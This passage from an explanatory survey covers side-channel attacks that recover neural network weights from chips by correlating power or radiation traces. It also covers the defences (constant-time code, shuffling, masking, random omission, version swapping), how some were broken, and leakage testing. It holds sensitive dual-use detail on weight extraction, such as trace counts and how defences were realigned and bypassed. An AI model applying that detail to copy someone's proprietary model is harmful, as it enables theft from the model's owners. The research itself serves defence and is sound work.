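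| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Original accuracy | Traces needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

The copy of the eight-layer network also worked as well as an exact copy for designing small changes to images that would fool the original.

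Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth and depends little on the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 support the second point, since they have similar numbers of weights but very different results. But three networks are too few to establish an exact rule, especially as the attack on the deepest one failed.

Approximate recovery of VGG-11's separate layers took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number had doubled with every layer from the second onward, the eleventh would have needed 256,000, but 20,000 were enough to restore the network's accuracy. Either the growth slows in later layers, or errors there reduce the copy's accuracy less.

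The attack on ResNet-18 used 200,000 traces and failed in the second-to-last layer. The calculation took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which the researchers estimate would cost over $5,000 to rent. Using more traces might have worked, but it would have been more expensive.

A failed attack can still be useful. The attacker can tell where recovery starts to fail, because the best candidate's correlation is no longer much higher than the others'. The researchers kept the layers before that point, gave the remaining layers new starting weights and trained the network on labelled images.

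Recovering more layers reduced the number of images needed to bring a copy within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy. The resulting copies were also better than a network trained from scratch for designing images that would fool the original. But the attacker needs labelled training data, which the attack in *CSI NN* did not require.

### What happens with realistic noise

The researchers then added random noise to the simulated bit counts. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, they needed about 200,000 traces to restore the accuracy of the eight-layer network, 40 times as many as without noise. At 8 bits they needed about 400,000, and at 16 bits 800,000 were not enough. They describe this growth as exponential too, but doubling the noise from 4 to 8 bits only doubled the number of traces, and they did not establish how many are needed at 16 bits.

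To find a realistic noise level, the researchers simulated the setting of *BarraCUDA*, using an EfficientNet-B0 with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces. They gave the attacker the correct earlier weights. With a noise standard deviation of 850 bits, the attack recovered 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76.39% of the 288 in the second. They could not calculate the noise directly from the published data, so they relied partly on private communication with the *BarraCUDA* team when they judged this result consistent with *BarraCUDA*.

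The same noise affected recovery of a trained EfficientNet-B0 much more when the attacker had to rely on previously recovered weights. Using suitable images, the most informative positions and 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, but only five (1.74%) of the second layer's. On the eight-layer network, it recovered 38.3% of the first layer.

Neighbouring weights are hard to separate at this noise level, as a rough calculation shows. If the 16 bits of each sum were random, the Hamming distance would typically vary by about 2 bits from one input to the next, while the noise varies by 850. The correct weight would then have a correlation of about 0.0024. The random error over 12.24 million traces is about 0.0003, so the attacker could detect that correlation. But neighbouring weights have almost the same correlation, so the noise can easily change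 their order.

These results measure exact recovery, so a weight with one wrong bit counts as a failure. The copy's weights may be closer to the originals than the percentages suggest. The test also changed the weights, the inputs and the handling of errors at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall from 85.76% to 33.9%.

### Does the attack scale linearly?

Batina and colleagues said that their attack scales linearly with network size. They also argued that real-valued weights can be easier to attack than cryptographic keys, because an approximate weight is still useful. The newer study supports that argument for functional recovery, but it contradicts the idea that an attacker can recover any number of layers from the same set of traces.

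Both sets of results can be correct because the targets were very different. The largest fully connected network in *CSI NN* had only five layers with weights, and recovering each weight to about two decimal places was enough. It used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors than 16-bit ones, and its microcontroller measurements were much less noisy than GPU measurements.

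*CSI NN* shows that an attacker can copy small trained networks on simple chips. It did not test a network deep enough to show whether the number of traces needed changes with depth. Qaiss and colleagues tested deeper networks, but only in simulation, and found that it does change.

### What the simulation does not cover

The simulation favoured the attacker, who in practice would also have to align the traces, find when the chip uses each weight and recover the batch normalization parameters.

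In one respect, however, the simulation gave the attacker less information than a real trace, because it used only one image position at a time for each weight, while a real trace contains the signals from all positions. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues combined several positions, and *BarraCUDA* suggests combining the partial sums of several images processed together. Such methods might reduce the number of traces needed, but nobody has tested them on all the layers of a deep trained network.

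The study also covers only one family of attacks. It did not test templates like those of Fillo and colleagues, and its results don't apply directly to the method of Coqueret and colleagues, which doesn't use correlation to find the weights.

All the simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers. The researchers left networks with integer weights for future work. These may be easier to recover because integer addition doesn't round, so neighbouring weights give different sums whenever the input isn't zero. Joud and colleagues also expected 8-bit weights to simplify the attack, because each has only 256 candidates, although the attacker would have to find the scale that converts the integers back to ordinary numbers. But integers don't make the data in deep layers more varied.

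Qaiss and colleagues doubt that current methods could recover a large language model. They point out that GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and PaLM, from 2022, has 118, compared with 21 in ResNet-18. They base this judgement on the trend in three image-recognition networks and did not simulate an attack on a language model. They expect that better measurements and more traces won't be enough to recover a complete modern network, and that attackers would need new methods.

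## Defences and their costs

Depth does little to protect a small network on a microcontroller, so its maker has to change how the chip computes. Each of the main defences reduces one kind of leak and leaves others open:

| Defence | What the chip does | Leak it targets | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Runs the same steps for every value | Running time | Power and radiation |
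| Shuffling | Multiplies in a random order | Power and radiation at a known moment | The same signal, spread over time |
| Masking | Splits each value into random parts | Any single reading of power or radiation | Combinations of readings |
| Random omission | Skips some multiplications | Power and radiation at a known moment | Which multiplications it skipped |
| Version swapping | Switches between trained sets of weights | Signals that repeat from run to run | The signal of each set |

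None of these is meant to hide the architecture, and most of the studies below assume that the attacker already knows it.

### Code that always takes the same time

Software floating-point multiplication takes a varying amount of time because the routine puts each product back into standard form. Maji and colleagues removed that step by giving all the weights in a layer the same exponent. The chip then stores only a sign and a scaled number for each weight, and multiplies the numbers as integers. Each weight takes up three bytes instead of four. Small weights lose some precision, and one about a thousandth the size of the largest keeps ten fewer significant bits.

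On the ATmega328P, the defence raised the time for a multiplication from an average of 148 cycles to a constant 300. It also made additions simpler, so 25 multiplications and additions together took only 25% longer (8,541 cycles instead of 6,828).

The defended ReLU uses a sign-bit mask like the one in X-Cube-AI. The program keeps only the bits that are 1 in both the mask and the neuron's sum. A positive sum such as 123 (01111011 in binary) gets the mask 11111111, which leaves it unchanged. A negative sum such as −123 gets the mask 00000000, which turns it into zero. Both cases take the same steps. The mask made ReLU slower for fixed-point numbers but faster for floating-point ones, where the program no longer needs a floating-point comparison.

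Power analysis still works against constant-time code because the same instructions switch different bits when they handle different data. Maji and colleagues attacked their own constant-time multiplication with correlation power analysis (CPA) and recovered the sign and size of a weight. The ReLU mask, which is all 1s or all 0s, is even easier to read. A statistical test could distinguish positive sums from negative ones after little more than 25 measurements.

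Chip designers can also try to keep the power constant. In dual-rail logic, every bit travels with its opposite, so 1011 travels with 0100, and any four-bit value and its opposite contain four 1s in total. This requires a custom circuit, so it can't be added to chips already on the market.

### Shuffling the multiplications

CPA compares the same moment in many traces, so it works best when the chip always multiplies the same weight at that moment. A neuron's products can be added in any order, so shuffling picks a new random order for each run.

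With 784 inputs, a given multiplication falls in a given time slot only once in 784 runs. This reduces the correlation in that slot by a factor of about 784. The number of traces needed rises with the square of that factor, so an attacker needs about 615,000 times as many. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues use the same rule in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021).

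But every trace still contains the signal somewhere. An attacker can add up the readings from all 784 slots, so the total always includes the right multiplication. The other slots add noise, but if the noise is independent between slots, the attacker needs only about 784 times as many traces. An attack that once took 1,000 traces would then take about 784,000, which is slow but possible.

The random order must also stay secret. Programs usually generate it with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. To choose among seven entries, the program divides a large random number by seven and uses the remainder. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the division leaks enough for an attacker to work out the remainders, undo the swaps and put the pieces of each trace back in order. Ganesan and colleagues proposed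 shuffling in hardware instead, which is only an option for new chips.

They also criticized an earlier design that randomized only the starting point. Ten multiplications can be done in 3,628,800 orders, but that design allows only ten of them, and an attacker who finds the starting point knows the whole order.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* describes a software fix. Suppose the random number is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The program multiplies 12 by a secret number, 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, such as 28. It divides the result, 64, by 7 and gets a remainder of 1. Using only doubling, addition and subtraction, it then multiplies this 1 by a second secret number, 5, to recover the correct remainder. The attacker may learn 64 and 1 from the division but doesn't know the second secret number.

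Shuffling the multiplications made the network 4% to 10% slower. On a Cortex-M4, the researchers recovered a weight of 1.43 from a few hundred traces without shuffling. With shuffling, they recovered only its sign from 50,000 traces, and even that may have been a side effect of the mostly positive numbers in the test. The neuron had only seven inputs, so the attack should have needed about 49 (seven squared) times as many traces with shuffling, or at most 25,000. It probably did worse because the other six multiplications added their own variation.

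### Masking

Masking hides the values a chip processes. The chip splits each input into two random parts, called shares, that add up to the original. It processes the shares separately and combines the results at the end.

Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 2 and inputs 5 and 7, so its sum is 29. The chip uses 8-bit registers, which start again from 0 after 255. It can split 5 into 200 and 61, because 261 wraps around to 5. The table shows two runs with the same inputs and different random numbers:

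| | Shares of 5 | Shares of 7 | Sum of first shares | Sum of second shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 200, 61 | 30, 233 | 148 | 137 | 29 |
| Run 2 | 17, 244 | 140, 123 | 75 | 210 | 29 |

In run 1, for example, 3 × 200 + 2 × 30 is 660, which wraps around to 148. The attacker knows the inputs 5 and 7 but not the numbers the chip multiplies, so they can't predict the Hamming weight of either partial sum.

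ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the total, which cannot be determined from either share alone. In run 1, the shares 148 and 137 represent −108 and −119 as signed 8-bit numbers, so applying ReLU to each would give 0 + 0 = 0. In run 2, it would give 75 + 0 = 75. The correct answer is 29 in both runs. Adding the shares first would give the right sign but would also expose the sum that masking is supposed to hide. The chip therefore needs special circuits that compute the sign without exposing the sum.

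*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) presented the first masked neural network accelerator, which ran an MNIST network with binary weights on an FPGA. Masking increased the accelerator's running time by a factor of 2.8 and its chip area by a factor of 2.3.

*MaskedNet* splits an input a into r and a − r, with a new random r each time. Because ordinary network arithmetic doesn't wrap around, the sign of a − r reveals something about a. For example, if a pixel is 0 and r is between 0 and 255, a − r can never be positive.

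In *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), the same three researchers broke addition down into masked operations on single bits. This let them mask every operation in the network, but the design took 5.9 times the area. They report a 3.5% increase in running time, although *Make Shuffling Great Again* gives the figure as 3.5 times. A later design used wraparound arithmetic for the network itself. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, other researchers broke that design using a power leak caused by heat.

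Two-share masking protects only against attacks that use one reading at a time. The two shares together still determine the input, so an attacker can combine a reading from each (a second-order attack). Noise and shuffling make this much harder, which is why *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* uses both. A designer can also use more shares, but the overhead grows roughly with the square of their number.

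### Skipping multiplications at random

Unlike ciphers, neural networks tolerate missing data. Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025) used this in *MACPruning* to design a defence with much lower overhead. In each run, the chip ignores a random set of input pixels and skips their multiplications in the first layer. Later multiplications then happen earlier than usual, and the partial sums depend on which pixels the chip used. The researchers argue that only the first layer needs protection, because an attacker has to recover it before attacking the next.

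If the chip skips each pixel with probability one half, the fifth multiplication happens at its original time only if the chip performs all the first five. The probability of that is 1/32, so by the square rule the attacker needs 1,024 times as many traces. For the j-th weight, the factor is 4ʲ. Ding and colleagues measured the loss of signal on a Cortex-M4, and it matched their formula.

One defence has the chip skip pixels at random. This reduces accuracy, so a trained map marks important pixels that the chip never skips. In one configuration, the map marked 40% of the pixels as important, and the chip skipped half of the others. MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.15% to about 91.5%, and the running time rose by 0.61%.

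Ding and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and can combine the signals from all possible sequences of multiplications. Such an attacker could recover about the first 160 of the 864 weights in the network's first layer without needing 1,000 times as many traces. The researchers estimated that a useful copy of the layer would require about 70% of the weights, and concluded that the defence was still strong enough.

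Their estimate assumed that the attacker couldn't see which pixels the chip had skipped. *Double Strike*, published by Casalino and colleagues in January 2026, showed that the attacker can see this in the trace. Using an important pixel, using an unimportant one and skipping one each produce a pattern of distinct length and shape. The attacker can recognize these patterns, keep the parts of each trace that belong to important pixels and realign them. The attacker also learns which inputs went into each partial sum.

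Casalino and colleagues tested this on the same 35 weights as in their baseline attack, 25 of which belonged to important pixels. With 50,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered three of the 25, so the defence worked against an attacker who didn't account for it. After sorting the traces, they recovered 24 of the 25. They had also failed to recover the remaining one from the unprotected chip. They also recovered all ten unimportant weights, which leaked during the important multiplications that followed.

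They had to reimplement *MACPruning* because the original code was not public, and they again gave the attacker the correct earlier weights. But the weakness doesn't depend on the details of their code. They also considered a version that treats all pixels alike except that it sometimes skips unimportant ones. An attacker could look for the pixels that the chip never skips. If the chip skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that a given one appears in every one of 20 traces is about one in a million.

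In the attacks on both *MACPruning* and Fisher–Yates shuffling, the attacker first recovered the random choices that the defence relies on and then used ordinary CPA. A test that runs only the old attack against a new defence can't find this kind of weakness. Designers should assume that the attacker knows the defence in full and will measure the code that implements it, including the random number handling.

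### What leakage tests can prove

Nobody can try every possible attack, so researchers often test whether the signal depends on the data at all. The standard method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA. The tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then compares the averages of the two groups at each moment:

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(sₓ²/n + sᵧ²/n)

x̄ and ȳ are the averages, sₓ and sᵧ are the spreads, and n is the number of traces in each group. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance alone would produce such a value in about 0.0007% of comparisons.

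The result depends heavily on n, the number of traces in each group. In the smart-card data from Kocher and colleagues, the averages differed by five units, with a spread of about 10. With 2,000 traces in each group, t is 15.8, which indicates a clear leak, but with 100 it is 3.5 and the card passes.

The t-test can also miss leaks that don't change the average. If one group of readings is 9 and 11 and the other is 5 and 15, both average 10, although the second varies much more. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, proposed using the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the full distributions. The tester sorts all 2n readings by size and counts how many of the i smallest come from the first group. If this count is Mᵢ, the score is

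A² = (1/n²) × Σ (2nMᵢ − ni)² / (i(2n − i))

If the groups are alike, Mᵢ stays close to i/2 and the score stays low. A threshold of 11.18 gives the same false alarm rate as a threshold of 4.5 in the t-test.

Mikulec and colleagues tried both the t-test and the Anderson–Darling test on the secure shuffling from *Make Shuffling Great Again*, which Breier and Hou had helped to design. The target was a neuron with 784 inputs, and each group contained 25,000 traces. In one comparison, the t-test found no leak, while the Anderson–Darling test flagged three of 108,300 readings. Three is not many, since chance alone would produce 0.7 on average. Stronger evidence came from an attack that combined two of the readings with the highest Anderson–Darling scores. With up to 50,000 traces, it recovered the exponent of a weight despite the shuffling. The attack failed when it used the two best readings from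 the t-test.

The attack did not recover the fraction bits, and the assumed range of weights left only 14 possible exponents. One of the two readings was among the last 200 in the trace, around when the neuron finishes its sum and applies ReLU. Shuffling can't hide the finished sum, because it is almost the same whatever order its terms are added in. This may explain the leak, though Mikulec and colleagues did not identify its source.

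Passing a leakage test shows only that the test found no leakage with that number of traces, that statistic and those inputs. A masked chip can pass a test that examines each reading separately and still leak information through pairs of readings. Failing a test doesn't prove that an attacker can recover the weights. *Kraken* used such a test to detect a single changed weight in Llama 3.2 1B, but identified only one of three weights.

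### Protecting a chip that is already on the market

Most of these defences need control over individual operations, which Google's Edge TPU doesn't offer. It can't choose between two instructions based on a value, for example. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian and colleagues instead trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, so that any combination of versions works. Each run uses a random combination, and two layers with three versions each give nine to choose from.

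To select a version without a choice of instructions, the chip multiplies the wanted version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds them up. In convolutional layers, it has to calculate the results of every version and discard all but one, which makes the defence expensive:

| Network | Versions | Running time | Model size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 96.6% → 97.2% |
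| Fully connected, MNIST | 8 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | 96.6% → 96.1% |
| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, first two layers protected | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | 87.4% → 87.1% |

With two versions, the highest t-value in the second layer of the MNIST network fell from 312 to 101, but in the first layer it barely changed, from 155 to 152. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to the signal from the inputs, which the defence doesn't hide. Their theory suggests that making the versions more different helps more than adding versions, because going from two to eight lowers t by at most about a quarter if the differences stay the same.

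They then trained eight very different versions. In most of the second layer, t fell below 4.5, although its peak remained slightly above, and in the first layer t still reached 42. This test used only 20,000 traces, while the earlier one used 100,000. Since t grows roughly with the square root of the number of traces, a value of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000.

Each run still uses a complete set of working weights, so swapping versions is not masking. An attacker who could sort the traces by version would need to recover only one version of each layer. Kurian and colleagues measured t-values but did not test this attack.

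### Protection in commercial hardware

Published research describes very little protection against these attacks in commercial inference chips. Mohammadi and colleagues write that makers have historically designed deep learning hardware for performance, not for resistance to side channels. Kurian and colleagues say that existing edge accelerators lack the features that earlier defences need, and present their own defence as the first to work on an unmodified Edge TPU. Neither paper reviews manufacturers' documentation, so some chips may have protections that these researchers don't mention.

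Published studies describe only partial protections, such as X-Cube-AI's constant-time ReLU, encrypted weights and Linux's restrictions on reading the energy meter, and none of these stops an attacker with a probe.
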